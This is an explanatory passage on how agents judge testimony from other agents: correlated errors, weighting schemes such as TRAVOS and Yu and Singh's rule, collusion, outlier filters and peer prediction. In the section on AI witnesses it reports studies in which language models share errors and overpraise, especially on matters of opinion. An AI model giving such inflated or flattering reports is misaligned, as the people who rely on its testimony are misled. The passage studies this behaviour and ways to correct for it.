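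p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two witnesses reported on the same 100 suppliers, each misjudged 20 of them, and both were wrong about the same 10. If their errors were unrelated, they would both have been wrong about roughly four. The formula becomes 0.10 = 0.04 + 0.16r, so r is 0.375 and the two witnesses count as about 1.5 independent ones. With more witnesses, the requester can average r over all the pairs.

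Few requesters will have 100 such cases, so a requester could instead estimate one r for each kind of pair, such as witnesses with the same owner or the same referrer. Its cases will also be biased, because it learns the truth only about suppliers it chose to deal with, and these are mostly the ones that witnesses praised. It will therefore detect witnesses that wrongly praised the same supplier, but rarely those that wrongly criticized the same one.

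Gorbett and colleagues also have a check that doesn't require known outcomes. The questioner puts two opposite claims to each witness separately, for example that a supplier delivers at least half its orders on time and that it delivers fewer than half on time. If two witnesses both accept both claims, they must share an error. If both accept the false claim and reject the true one, they also share an error, but the check misses it because their answers are consistent. A witness that reports only counts can't contradict itself in this way.

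### Witnesses that run on similar AI models

Software agents built on language models may judge a piece of work in the same way even when they have different owners. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had guessed at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

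Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The majority was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single model on 71.8%, while a majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The estimate of the effective number settled after about 200 items.

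Human judges did better on the same tasks. Ten of them were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, but this is probably an overestimate because Kohli took the majority view of the same pool of people as the right answer.

Choosing models from different developers helps only a little. In Kohli's test, pairs from the same developer had a correlation of 0.44 and pairs from different developers 0.39, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues found a larger drop, from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' judgements, that share rose slightly.

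Their formula shows why. If two models are each wrong 20% of the time, cutting r from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance that both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Cutting both error rates to 15% and leaving r at 0.36 lowers it to 6.8%. Accuracy therefore matters more than variety with two witnesses, but variety matters more than this example suggests when there are twenty, because r limits how much their combined evidence is worth.

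A majority vote can also miss an answer that some voters got right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions.

These tests had all the models judge the same items, whereas witnesses usually judge different transactions. Two witnesses may both tend to overlook a certain fault, but this leads them to make the same mistake only if the fault turns up in both their orders. For short records, the correlation between witnesses is therefore probably lower than 0.39. The correlation also depends on what they report. Recording whether a file arrived takes almost no judgement, but an agent that records whether a market analysis was good relies on its model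 for the whole verdict.

A witness may also share errors with the target. Kim and colleagues had some models grade the answers of others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated models more accurate than itself. If a data service and its customers run on similar models, the customers may honestly report failed transactions as successes, and comparing their reports would not reveal the mistake.

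### Praise that all the witnesses share

Another error that witnesses can share is a habit of praising, and asking more witnesses does not average it out. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025), twenty agents, all running GPT-4o mini, could gossip about one another after each meeting. In a scenario about joining an energy-saving programme, about 90% of the gossip was positive, which the paper contrasts with human gossip. But about 85% of the agents were taking part in the programme by the end, so much of the praise was deserved. A test with mostly uncooperative agents would better show whether agents report bad conduct.

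Other measurements gave similar results for different kinds of praise. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) reports that conversations among language models contain more agreement, praise and optimism than human ones. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) measured how often newer models praise their users too much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41.9% of its answers on moral reasoning, but in only 1.3% on economics and 0.3% on chemistry. GPT-5.4 did so in 53.9% of its answers on moral reasoning.

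These rates can't be carried over to witnesses, because a supplier is not the witness's user and the witness has less reason to flatter it. The difference between subjects is more useful, since the models overpraised where quality was a matter of opinion but hardly ever where there was a right answer. A requester should therefore get a less inflated answer by asking an AI witness how many deliveries arrived by the agreed date than by asking whether the supplier is good.

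## Weighting witnesses by how accurate they have been

A requester that deals with the target also learns something about the witnesses. Suppose the kitchen fitter's agent praises a new hinge supplier, a shopfitter's agent warns against it, and the furniture maker orders anyway. If the hinges arrive on time and fit, the kitchen fitter's agent gave the better testimony. The requester can record this by giving each witness a weight from 0 to 1, which sets how much that witness's next testimony counts, whichever supplier it concerns.

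Each requester keeps its own weights, which measure how well each witness's reports have predicted that requester's experience. This is not quite the same as measuring honesty. If suppliers serve the kitchen fitter well but neglect small workshops, the fitter's truthful reports will mislead the furniture maker, which will lower the fitter's weight.

### Full trust until a witness is wrong

Yu and Singh added weights to their referral system in 2003, after a first version that took every witness at its word. They considered three kinds of lie. If a witness has given the target a grade x between 0 and 1, it may report

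- 1 − x, the complement, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1
- x + α(1 − x), an exaggeration upwards
- x − αx/(1 − α), an exaggeration downwards.

The number α sets the size of the exaggeration. The last formula gives negative grades once α passes one half, so it only makes sense for small values. The simulations mostly used 0.1, a mild distortion that turns a grade of 0.5 into 0.55 or 0.44. A witness in this system reports what fraction of its grades reached an upper threshold of 0.5, so lowering a grade from 0.9 to 0.8 changes nothing, and only a grade close to the threshold drops out of the count.

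The rule for adjusting weights adapts the weighted majority algorithm (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1994), which combines the predictions of several advisers when nobody knows beforehand which are good.

1. The requester gives every witness a weight w of 1.
2. It multiplies a witness's beliefs in "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy" by w and moves the remainder to "undecided". With a weight of 0.5, a report of 0.8, 0 and 0.2 becomes 0.4, 0 and 0.6.
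3. It merges the adjusted reports with Dempster's rule and decides whether to deal.
4. After the deal it grades the service from 0 to 1. It turns each report into a single probability, p = (t + q)/(1 + q), where t is the belief in "trustworthy" and q is the undecided part. Then it multiplies the witness's weight by 1 − |p − outcome|/2.

Suppose two witnesses have had the same good experience of a supplier. One reports 0.8 for "trustworthy" and 0.2 for "undecided", so p is 1/1.2 = 0.83. The other lies and reports 0.8 for "untrustworthy" and 0.2 for "undecided", so p is 0.2/1.2 = 0.17. The furniture maker's agent grades its own order 0.9. The honest witness's weight is multiplied by 0.97 and the liar's by 0.63. After four such deals, the honest witness's weight is 0.87 and the liar's is 0.16.

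In step 4, Yu and Singh's text calculates p from the report as the witness gave it, as in this example, but their printed formula uses the report after the requester has discounted it. The printed formula therefore penalizes honest witnesses for the requester's own doubts. If the honest witness's weight has dropped to 0.5, its discounted report gives a p of only 0.63, and the same good delivery lowers its weight by 14% instead of 3%.

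The multiplier is never more than 1, so a witness that misjudged a few suppliers early on never regains the weight it lost. Even the honest witness in the example, whose reports were close but not exact, would be down to 0.51 after twenty deals. Falling weights do no harm in the original algorithm, which divides by the sum of the weights, so only their ratios matter. In Yu and Singh's version, a low weight turns belief into indecision, and a requester whose witnesses have all lost weight becomes less certain about every target. A witness the requester has never used starts at 1 and outranks the ones it has tested, which also gives a liar a reason to take a new name.

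When each outcome is either good or bad, the rule can also favour a witness that exaggerates over one that tells the truth. Suppose a supplier keeps 80% of its contracts, and eight of ten deals go well. A witness that truthfully reports 0.8 ends with a weight of 0.9⁸ × 0.6² ≈ 0.15, while one that always reports 1 is penalised only for the two failures and ends with 0.25. This happens because the penalty uses the plain difference between forecast and outcome, which favours rounding a probable success up to a certain one. If the requester squared the difference before halving it, the honest witness would end with 0.39 and the exaggerating one with 0.25.

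### Thirty deceivers among a hundred agents

Yu and Singh tested the rule in their simulated network of 100 agents, where ten agents gave complementary ratings, ten exaggerated upwards and ten exaggerated downwards. Every 500 cycles, ten requesters estimated how trustworthy the other agents were, and the error was the gap between the estimate and the requester's own rating. The error fell from 0.31 at the start to about 0.17 after 5,000 cycles and below 0.05 after 8,000. Over the first 5,000 cycles, the average weight of the agents giving complementary ratings dropped from 1 to about 0.2, while the honest witnesses' weights hardly changed.

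Asking more witnesses helped much less. At 5,000 cycles, going from one witness to six reduced the error only from 20% to 17%. Yu and Singh suggest this was because only a tenth of the agents told outright lies and because adjusting the weights mattered more than the number of witnesses.

Some of the improvement probably came from the witnesses' growing experience, not from the weights. At the start, every agent was wholly undecided about every other, so even honest witnesses had nothing to report. They gained that experience over thousands of queries. Yu and Singh do not report a run with the weights fixed at 1, which would have separated the two effects. The learning was also slow for a small buyer, since 8,000 cycles come to about 80 queries per agent.

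### Judging a report by what followed similar reports

In TRAVOS, Teacy and colleagues instead start by distrusting witnesses. They also avoid giving a witness a single weight for all its reports, because its positive reports may be reliable and its negative ones unreliable.

The requester sorts reports by the estimate they imply into five bins: 0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4, and so on up to 1. A report of (8, 2) implies an estimate of 0.75 and goes into the fourth bin. The requester then looks up all its earlier deals that followed a report from this witness in the same bin, and counts how many went well. Suppose there were thirteen, nine good and four bad. These outcomes define their own beta curve, and the share of its area between 0.6 and 0.8 is the witness's accuracy for reports of this kind, in this case 0.59.

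With no earlier deals the curve is flat, so each of the five bins holds a fifth of its area. An unknown witness therefore gets an accuracy of 0.2, whereas Yu and Singh would give it a weight of 1. With wider bins the requester tolerates more error, and with a single bin from 0 to 1 every witness would be rated perfectly accurate.

Next, the requester shrinks the report towards "no information", which means the flat curve, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289. If the accuracy is a, and the report has an average of E and a standard deviation of σ, the adjusted values are

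E′ = 0.5 + a(E − 0.5)
σ′ = 0.289 + a(σ − 0.289).

It then finds the record that would produce a curve of this average and width:

s′ = E′²(1 − E′)/σ′² − E′ − 1
u′ = E′(1 − E′)²/σ′² − (1 − E′) − 1.

For a report of (8, 2), E is 0.75 and σ is 0.120. If the witness's accuracy is 0.6, E′ is 0.65 and σ′ is 0.188, so the report counts as about (2.55, 0.91), or roughly three and a half transactions instead of ten. The requester adds these counts to those from the other witnesses.

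Multiplying both counts by 0.6 would be simpler, but it would leave the requester open to inflated figures. Teacy and colleagues illustrate the danger with a record of roughly 800 transactions that gives an estimate of 0.66. Pooling it with 400 transactions split evenly between successes and failures lowers the estimate to 0.61. Pooling it with 10,000 evenly split transactions lowers the estimate to 0.51, so the original 800 hardly matter. Adjusting the width of the curve instead discounts large claimed counts much more heavily than small ones.

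| Accuracy of the witness | (8, 2) counts as | (0, 500) counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (no history) | (0.54, 0.26) | (0.40, 1.09) |
| 0.6 | (2.55, 0.91) | (1.17, 7.63) |
| 0.9 | (5.98, 1.65) | (1.65, 47.6) |
| 1 | (8, 2) | (0, 500) |

At an accuracy of 0.6, five hundred invented failures count as fewer than nine transactions, whereas multiplying the count by 0.6 would have left three hundred. The adjusted record also contains about one success that nobody reported, because the method pulls every report towards an even split of successes and failures. In the drawer-runner example, the kitchen fitter's false report of (0, 500) lowered the pooled estimate to 0.02. If the requester adjusts that report at an accuracy of 0.6 and accepts the other two witnesses' reports unchanged, the estimate is 0.51, still well below the 0.8 that an honest report would have given.

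### Tests with twenty witnesses

Teacy and colleagues simulated a buyer that had to judge 101 providers, whose true success rates ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, using only the reports of 20 witnesses. Accurate witnesses passed on their records unchanged, lying witnesses reported one minus their true estimate, and noisy witnesses added random error. They compared the buyer's estimates with those of a version of the Beta Reputation System that discards reports far from the average, and with those of a buyer that guessed 0.5 for every provider, which was wrong by 0.25 on average.

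| Lying witnesses among 20 | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Both methods beat the constant guess |
| 10 | Both beat the constant guess; TRAVOS improves with experience of the witnesses |
| 20 | Both do worse than the constant guess; TRAVOS less so |

Whenever there were liars, the TRAVOS buyer's error was no larger than that of the filtering method, and it shrank as the buyer gained experience of each witness. The filtering method does not use this experience, so its error stayed the same. The filtering method did slightly better only when all 20 witnesses were noisy and the buyer had dealt with each fewer than ten times. Random errors cancel out on average, so dropping the extreme reports works quite well against them.

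Twenty liars can distort the estimate even though each new witness counts for little, because small amounts add up when the witnesses agree. Suppose a provider deserves an estimate of 0.75 and all twenty witnesses report (2, 8). At an accuracy of 0.2, each report counts as (0.26, 0.54). Together they come to (5.3, 10.9), which gives an estimate of 0.35. With no reports, the estimate would be 0.5, which is closer to 0.75.

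How quickly a lying witness is detected depends on which provider it lies about. If it puts an excellent provider in the lowest bin, two good deals with that provider lower the witness's accuracy in that bin from 0.2 to 0.008. If it reports 0.3 for a provider whose true rate is 0.7, one good deal and one bad one raise its accuracy to 0.25, and lowering it to 0.03 takes about ten deals, seven of them good. This kind of liar tells the truth about a provider with a rate of 0.5. The five bins slow learning further, because ten earlier dealings spread evenly over them leave two in each. This may be why ten dealings with each witness failed to protect a buyer when half the witnesses lied, although twenty were enough.

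### When doubt about a witness becomes doubt about the target

A weight can make the combined estimate worse if the requester applies it at the wrong step of the calculation. Bista and colleagues apply Yu and Singh's weights to the beta estimate, multiplying each witness's estimate by that witness's weight and averaging the products.

| Witness's record | Weight × estimate from the record |
|---|---|
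| (2, 6) | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 |
| (5, 5) | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 |
| (6, 2) | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| (0, 8) | 0 × 0.1 = 0 |
| (8, 0) | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 |

The products add up to 1.985. Dividing by the five witnesses gives 0.40, and dividing by the sum of the weights, 3.05, gives 0.65. The requester's calculation is described only as "an average of the scores weighted by θ", where θ is the weight, which could mean either. A buyer that wants a supplier to succeed more than half the time would reject this one under the first reading and accept it under the second.

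Dividing by the number of witnesses lowers a supplier's score when the requester doubts the witnesses. If five witnesses each report (8, 0) and the requester half trusts each of them, the supplier scores 0.45, which is lower than a supplier with an even record, despite having forty successes and no failures. If the requester trusts none of them, the supplier scores 0, as though they had all given it the lowest possible rating. Dividing by the sum of the weights avoids this, but the result is undefined when all the weights are 0.

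The safest choice is probably to multiply the counts by the weights before pooling them. The five records then total (17.55, 8.35) and the estimate is 0.66. With no trusted witnesses, the totals are (0, 0) and the estimate is 0.5 with a flat curve, which is correct for a requester with no evidence it trusts. This method is vulnerable to inflated records, so the requester would also need to limit how many transactions one witness can claim.

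Bista and colleagues give half the weight in their final score to the witnesses and half to the target's own account of itself, which is 25 successes in 45 transactions, or 0.56. They publish a total of 0.43, with 0.28 from the target's account and 0.15 from the witnesses. Their formula, with the division by five, gives 0.28 + 0.20 = 0.48, and the other reading gives 0.60. The 0.15 equals the first witness's product in their table and may have come from there.

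Bista and colleagues also weight witnesses differently from Yu and Singh, who multiply a witness's weight by 1 − |p − outcome|/2 after every deal, so that repeated errors accumulate. Bista and colleagues use that multiplier itself as the weight. Since p and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, the weight can never be less than 0.5, so the weight of 0 in their example could not arise. A witness that is completely wrong every time would always keep half its influence.

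### Reading a biased witness correctly

Discounting loses information when a witness is wrong in a regular way. If the shopfitter's agent always gives three stars where the furniture maker would give five, its reports are as useful as anybody's once the requester knows to add two. A complementary liar is just as useful, since the requester can reverse its reports. But Yu and Singh's rule cuts the liar's weight to about 0.2, and the accuracy TRAVOS assigns it falls towards zero.

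Teacy, Luck and colleagues, in *An Efficient and Versatile Approach to Trust and Reputation*, make this criticism of discounting in general, including TRAVOS, which three of the four authors had worked on. They also concede that TRAVOS uses rules of thumb to assess and discount its witnesses, so it lacks the guarantees of a full application of probability theory. They consider the model in *A Probabilistic Model for Trust and Reputation* (Vogiatzis, MacGillivray and Chli, 2010) the only discounting model free of such rules. That model handles only yes-or-no outcomes, and its witnesses report an estimate without saying how much evidence is behind it, so the main benefit of reporting counts is lost.

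Their own model, HABIT, uses any statistical relation between a witness's reports and the requester's later experiences to predict the next outcome. A witness whose reports have no relation to the outcomes has no influence on the prediction. *Bayesian Reputation Modeling in E-Marketplaces Sensitive to Subjectivity, Deception and Change*, by Regan, Poupart and Cohen, introduced BLADE, an earlier model of this kind designed to interpret subjective witnesses as well as deceptive ones. In the HABIT experiments, HABIT's predictions were up to twice as accurate as BLADE's.

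A TRAVOS requester keeps enough history for a simple version of the same idea. Suppose a witness has put ten suppliers in the lowest bin, and the requester's deals with them went well nine times and badly once. TRAVOS computes an accuracy close to zero for the witness and ignores its next report in that bin. But the requester could use those ten outcomes to estimate 10/12 = 0.83 for a supplier that this witness puts there.

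*PRep* (Haghpanah and desJardins, 2012) describes how to correct reports from witnesses that are consistently too positive or too negative. An optimist changes each failure it saw into a success with a fixed probability ω, and a pessimist changes successes into failures in the same way. The requester deals with one target itself, asks the witness about the same target, and calculates which of fifteen types (seven degrees of optimism, seven of pessimism, and no bias) best explains the difference. It can then undo the bias in the witness's reports about other targets. An optimist that saw s successes in n transactions will report about s + ω(n − s) successes. With ω = 0.4, a report of 16 successes and 4 failures therefore corresponds to (16 − 0.4 × 20)/0.6 = 13.3 successes and 6.7 failures.

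They tested this with agents playing repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The requester played ten rounds with a target and received reports from ten witnesses that had each also played ten rounds with it. About 41% of the witnesses were unbiased. The average error in estimating the target's competence (how often it managed to do what it intended) was 0.043, against 0.078 for TRAVOS, and the requester's average payoff per round rose from 2.09 to 2.26. The advantage disappeared once the requester had played about 30 rounds with the target, because by then its own experience was enough. In another test, a requester that took the reports of a 40% optimist at face value did about as well as one without reports.

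An optimist looks unbiased when it reports on a target that never fails, because it has no failures to change. In a trial with equal numbers of each type of witness, Haghpanah and desJardins classified about 28 of 100 witnesses as unbiased when about 7 were. Reports on several targets of different quality would expose more of the biased witnesses. The method also assumes that a witness has the same bias towards everyone, whereas a real witness may overrate its partners and underrate its competitors.

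Correcting a witness's reports is riskier than ignoring them. An ignored witness can do no further damage, but if the requester has learned to reverse a liar's reports, the liar can mislead the requester by starting to tell the truth. Haghpanah and desJardins partly guard against this by assuming that the witness does not know whether the requester has already dealt with the target, so it cannot tell which of its reports are being checked.

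### How much shared history a requester needs

All these methods require the requester to meet the same witness repeatedly, and to deal with some of the suppliers the witness has described. Zhang and Cohen, in *A Personalized Approach to Address Unfair Ratings in Multiagent Reputation Systems*, give a rule for how much is enough. They compare the requester's ratings with the witness's wherever both have rated the same supplier at about the same time, and treat the share of matching pairs as the witness's trustworthiness. To know this share to within an error ε with confidence γ, the requester needs

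N = −ln((1 − γ)/2) / (2ε²)

pairs. At a confidence of 0.8, that is 115 pairs for an error of 0.1, 51 for 0.15 and 29 for 0.2. A furniture maker that takes on ten new suppliers a year, and finds that the kitchen fitter has used all of them, would need nearly three years to collect 29 pairs.

The method has an advantage over waiting for testimony to prove right or wrong, because the two histories may already exist. The requester can ask a new witness about suppliers the requester knows well and compare the answers at once, though a clever witness may recognise the test and answer honestly. Zhang and Cohen match ratings only within a short window, such as a day, so that a change in a supplier's behaviour does not make an honest witness look dishonest. A shorter window leaves fewer pairs of ratings to compare.

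A requester with fewer than N pairs makes up the difference with the witness's public standing, which is how often the witness has agreed with the majority of raters. This works if the majority is honest. A smaller accepted error requires more pairs, so public standing gets more weight when the requester has too few. In one of Zhang and Cohen's examples, the requester has 15 pairs with each witness, and most raters lie. On the pairs alone, an honest witness scores 0.94 and a liar 0.06, but their public standings are 0.04 and 0.96. If the requester accepts an error of only 0.1, it needs 115 pairs, so its own 15 get a weight of 15/115, and the liar scores 0.84 to the honest witness's 0.16. If it accepts an error of 0.25, it needs only 19 pairs, and the honest witness scores 0.75 to the liar's 0.25.

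In Zhang and Cohen's simulation, the requester had many more ratings in common with each adviser. The requester and each of 80 advisers rated 80 of the same 100 providers, so the requester and any one adviser had about 64 in common. The combined score stayed reliable even when 60% of the advisers were dishonest. Agents that buy from one another today rarely share that much history. Few of the buyers in Ramji and colleagues' payment data came back within a month, so most of the witnesses whose weights a requester had learned would be gone.

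Some filters judge a testimony by comparing it with the requester's own experience of the same target. In a survey of such filters in *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques*, Han Yu (2016) points out that the requester asks witnesses because it lacks that experience. The requester can instead use weights learned from testimonies about other suppliers, but this works only if a witness that is truthful about a hinge supplier is also truthful about a lock supplier.

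The requester must also decide how much weight to give its own record relative to the witnesses' reports. Many of the models in Yu's survey weight the two equally. One model raises the weight of the requester's own record from 0 to 1 as its dealings with the supplier approach the number given by Zhang and Cohen's formula. For an error of 0.1, that number is 115 dealings with a single supplier. Yu objects that by then the requester ignores witnesses, even though the supplier may change.

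### Witnesses that are honest until it matters

A witness can build up a high weight with accurate reports and then use it to pass off a lie. Suppose a witness has praised twenty excellent suppliers, and the requester's deals with all of them went well. In TRAVOS its accuracy for such praise is 0.99. It now claims (500, 0) for a supplier that it secretly owns, and the requester counts the claim as about (301, 1). TRAVOS gives almost no protection against inflated figures in this case, because its protection works only on witnesses with doubtful histories. If the deal then goes badly, the witness's accuracy drops only to 0.95, and it can do the same again. Yu and Singh's rule is stricter, since a serious lie cuts the witness's weight by nearly half and the witness can't regain it.

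Wang, Muller and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?* that this is far from the worst a dishonest witness can do. They measured harm by how much the requester can learn from a witness's reports about what the witness really saw. A yes-or-no report from a witness known to be honest carries one bit, enough to settle a question whose two answers are equally likely.

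If half the witnesses are honest, each gives five reports, and the requester can check afterwards whether each report was true, then a dishonest witness that always lies still gives the requester four of the five bits of information. So does one that tells the truth a few times and then lies, because the requester only has to find out which sort of witness it has and can then reverse the lies. The most harmful witness mixes truth and lies almost at random, avoiding only the pattern of five true reports in a row. It tells the truth first with probability 15/31, and if it has been truthful so far, that probability falls with each report until the fifth is certain to be a lie. The requester then gets about 1.5 bits out of five. To make five reports worthless, dishonest witnesses would have to outnumber honest ones by 31 to 1.

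A requester learns nothing about its witnesses from experience if it can't check their reports afterwards, as when a buyer of market forecasts can't tell a good one from a bad one. If half of the witnesses are dishonest, they can then make all the reports worthless by lying every time. To have the same effect when more than half are dishonest, they must sometimes tell the truth, so that a report is right exactly half the time.

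These results are less relevant to the furniture maker's problem than they seem. Wang and colleagues give every report the same importance, so a lie about a box of screws counts as much as a lie about a machine that costs a year's profit. A witness whose only lie is about the largest order therefore provides nearly all the information but may still take most of the money. Wang and colleagues also assume that the requester draws every possible conclusion from what it hears, including by reversing a known liar's reports. A requester that only lowers weights learns much less from the same reports.

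The requester could judge a witness using only the reports it gave before deals of a similar size. But large orders are rare, so the requester would have few outcomes to judge by. Under TRAVOS, the report of a witness with no relevant history is weighted as fewer than two transactions, however many the witness reports.

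## Witnesses who collude

Learned weights are set for each witness separately, so they work badly against witnesses that have agreed on what to report. For example, a rival of the hinge supplier might persuade six agents to tell the furniture maker that the supplier delivers late. All six may have a record of honest reports, or no record, and their reports confirm one another.

In 2000, Chrysanthos Dellarocas distinguished two forms of collusion. In ballot stuffing, a supplier arranges for witnesses to give it unfairly high ratings. In bad-mouthing, witnesses agree to give a supplier unfairly low ratings, usually to help its competitors. The men who sold the fake painting on eBay got some of their good ratings through ballot stuffing.

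Bad-mouthing is harder to discover, because a requester that believes false blame buys elsewhere and never tests it. The liars then keep their weights.

### When the referrer belongs to the group

Referrals add a risk because a dishonest referrer can choose the witnesses. Suppose B, one of the requester's four neighbours, secretly works for the supplier. With a branching factor of 4, B can name four accomplices, who each report (19, 1). If those four instead each refer the requester to four more, there are 16 false witnesses. At depth 6, the limit in Yu and Singh's simulations, one dishonest neighbour could supply 1,024. The honest neighbours can't supply as many witnesses, because most of the agents they name have never bought from the supplier.

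Weighting witnesses does little against B, which gave no testimony to be judged by and can name new accomplices for the next supplier. Yu and Singh's requester would trust these new witnesses fully. In TRAVOS, sixteen reports of (19, 1) from unknown witnesses together still count as about (13, 5), which raises the estimate for an otherwise unknown supplier from 0.5 to 0.70. The requester can blame B as a referrer, but Yu and Singh's halving rule passes only a sixteenth of the blame for a false witness at depth 6 back to B.

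This limits what a requester can conclude when the witnesses agree. Suppose it thinks a supplier is as likely to be good as bad, and an honest witness judges suppliers correctly nine times in ten. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the referrer is dishonest and names only agents that will praise the supplier. If one referrer names n witnesses and all of them praise the supplier, the odds that it is good are

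(0.95 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.1ⁿ + 0.05) to 1.

If one witness praises the supplier, the probability that the supplier is good is 86%. With three witnesses it is 94%, but with ten it falls to 88%. Ten honest witnesses would probably include one that misjudged the supplier, so unanimous praise from ten suggests collusion. Two witnesses named by different neighbours bring the probability to 97%, provided the neighbours are not working together. The requester can therefore use its TrustNet to group witnesses by the neighbour that named them before it counts them.

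### Dropping the reports that the majority contradicts

Some filters need no history with the witnesses. They compare the reports about one target and discard those that stand out. Andrew Whitby, Audun Jøsang and Jadwiga Indulska added such a filter to the Beta Reputation System in 2004. It works as follows:

1. The requester pools all the records and computes the estimate.
2. For each witness, it draws the beta curve of that witness's record alone and finds the range that leaves 1% of the area in each tail.
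3. If the pooled estimate falls outside a witness's range, the requester discards that witness's record.
4. It pools the remaining records and repeats the test until it discards nobody.

Suppose five witnesses have each placed ten orders with a supplier, and nine of each witness's orders went well. Honest witnesses report (9, 1), and liars swap the figures and report (1, 9). The range is 0.53 to 0.99 for an honest record and 0.01 to 0.47 for a false one.

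| Liars among the five | First pooled estimate | Records the test discards | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | none | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.73 | the liar's | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.58 | both liars' | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.42 | both honest witnesses' | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.27 | the honest witness's | 0.12 |

The filter fully corrects the estimate when there are two liars, but with three it makes a bad estimate much worse because it removes the only evidence in the supplier's favour. If two of four witnesses lie, the pooled estimate is 0.50, which lies outside all four ranges, so the requester discards every record.

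The group can also divide its lie among many small reports. A report of one bad order, (0, 1), is consistent with almost any supplier, since its range runs up to 0.9. Suppose four honest witnesses each report (9, 1) and the group adds twenty reports of (0, 1). The estimate falls from 0.88 to 0.60, and the test discards nobody. With thirty such reports, the first estimate is 0.51, just below the honest witnesses' range. The test then discards all four honest witnesses and leaves an estimate of 0.03, although they reported forty orders and the liars only thirty.

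Dellarocas's own filter, also from 2000, splits a seller's ratings into a high and a low cluster and keeps only the low one. If five witnesses report success rates of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.95 and 1.00, the filter discards the last two as likely ballot stuffing and estimates 0.55 from the rest. When all the witnesses are honest, their reports are close together, so discarding the higher ones reduces accuracy only slightly.

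This filter makes bad-mouthing more effective, because the false reports form the low cluster. Dellarocas proposed preventing bad-mouthing by having the marketplace hide traders' identities from one another, so that nobody could pick out a competitor to harm. That is impossible in a referral network, because the requester has to name the target to ask about it.

### The filter against learned weights

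Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen, in *A Detailed Comparison of Probabilistic Approaches for Coping with Unfair Ratings*, tested Whitby's filter against TRAVOS and against Zhang and Cohen's personalised model, which judges a witness by the requester's history with that witness and by how often the witness has agreed with the majority. They simulated a market of 90 buyers and six sellers over 60 days. Two sellers always delivered, two cheated in a quarter of their sales and two in half. Buyers judged sellers only by other buyers' ratings, and between 20% and 80% of the buyers lied. Each day six buyers left and six new ones joined.

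They scored each method on how well it told liars from honest buyers. A score of 1 means perfect detection, 0 means guessing and −1 means getting every buyer wrong. The personalised model scored highest at every share of liars, and TRAVOS came second. The filter scored close to 0 when half the buyers lied and much lower when most did. In a 120-day run with half the buyers lying, the filter ended up labelling nearly every buyer a liar, just as it discards all the records in the example with four witnesses.

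With 30% liars, the filter and the personalised model both did much better than TRAVOS in the first ten days, because TRAVOS's buyers had not yet dealt with enough sellers to judge anyone's testimony. After 30 days the filter fell behind TRAVOS. Zhang and colleagues traced the decline to the filter rejecting honest buyers with short records. Once a good seller has 500 successes and no failures, its estimate is 0.998. The range for an honest customer who reports only one, two or three good orders stops just short of that, so the filter rejects the customer.

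The personalised model did worse with 40% liars because it still relied partly on majority opinion. When sellers were honest at first and then cheated for the rest of the period, TRAVOS's ability to spot liars fell almost to the level of guessing, because it penalised witnesses who had truthfully praised those sellers before they changed.

Zhang and Cohen designed the winning model, and the team chose its weighting to give the best results, though it also chose the number of bins in TRAVOS this way. The simulated liars rated sellers unfairly but did not split their lies into many short records or save them for the largest orders, so the test probably overstates how well all three methods work.

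In a referral network, the effect of liars depends on their share of the witnesses the search finds. Even if only 5% of the agents in a market are liars, they can be the majority of a requester's witnesses if one of them is its neighbour and refers it to the others. A filter that relies on the majority then discards the honest witnesses found through the requester's other neighbours.

### Paying witnesses for honest reports

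Another approach is to pay witnesses so that truthful reports earn them the most. This is easy if the facts come out later, as they do with weather forecasts. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) covers cases where the facts never come out. Its method, called peer prediction, compares each witness's report with another witness's.

Paying witnesses only for agreeing with each other does not ensure honest reports. In one example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality, and a customer has a good experience with probability 0.85 if the quality is high and 0.45 if it is low. After a bad experience, a customer suspects that the quality is low, but still thinks the next customer has a 0.54 probability of a good experience. A customer paid for agreement would therefore report "good" despite the bad experience.

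Peer prediction instead pays a witness according to how well its report predicts the next witness's report. The witness reports only "good" or "bad", and a central body uses this to calculate the probability that the next witness will report "good", which is 0.71 after "good" and 0.54 after "bad". The witness's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that this forecast gave to the next witness's actual report. If the next witness is honest, a witness who had a bad experience scores −0.69 on average for the truth and −0.76 for a false "good". Telling the truth also scores higher on average after a good experience.

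Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which report is best, so the central body can avoid negative payments by adding 1.25. If it pays in dollars, honest witnesses then earn 62 cents each on average.

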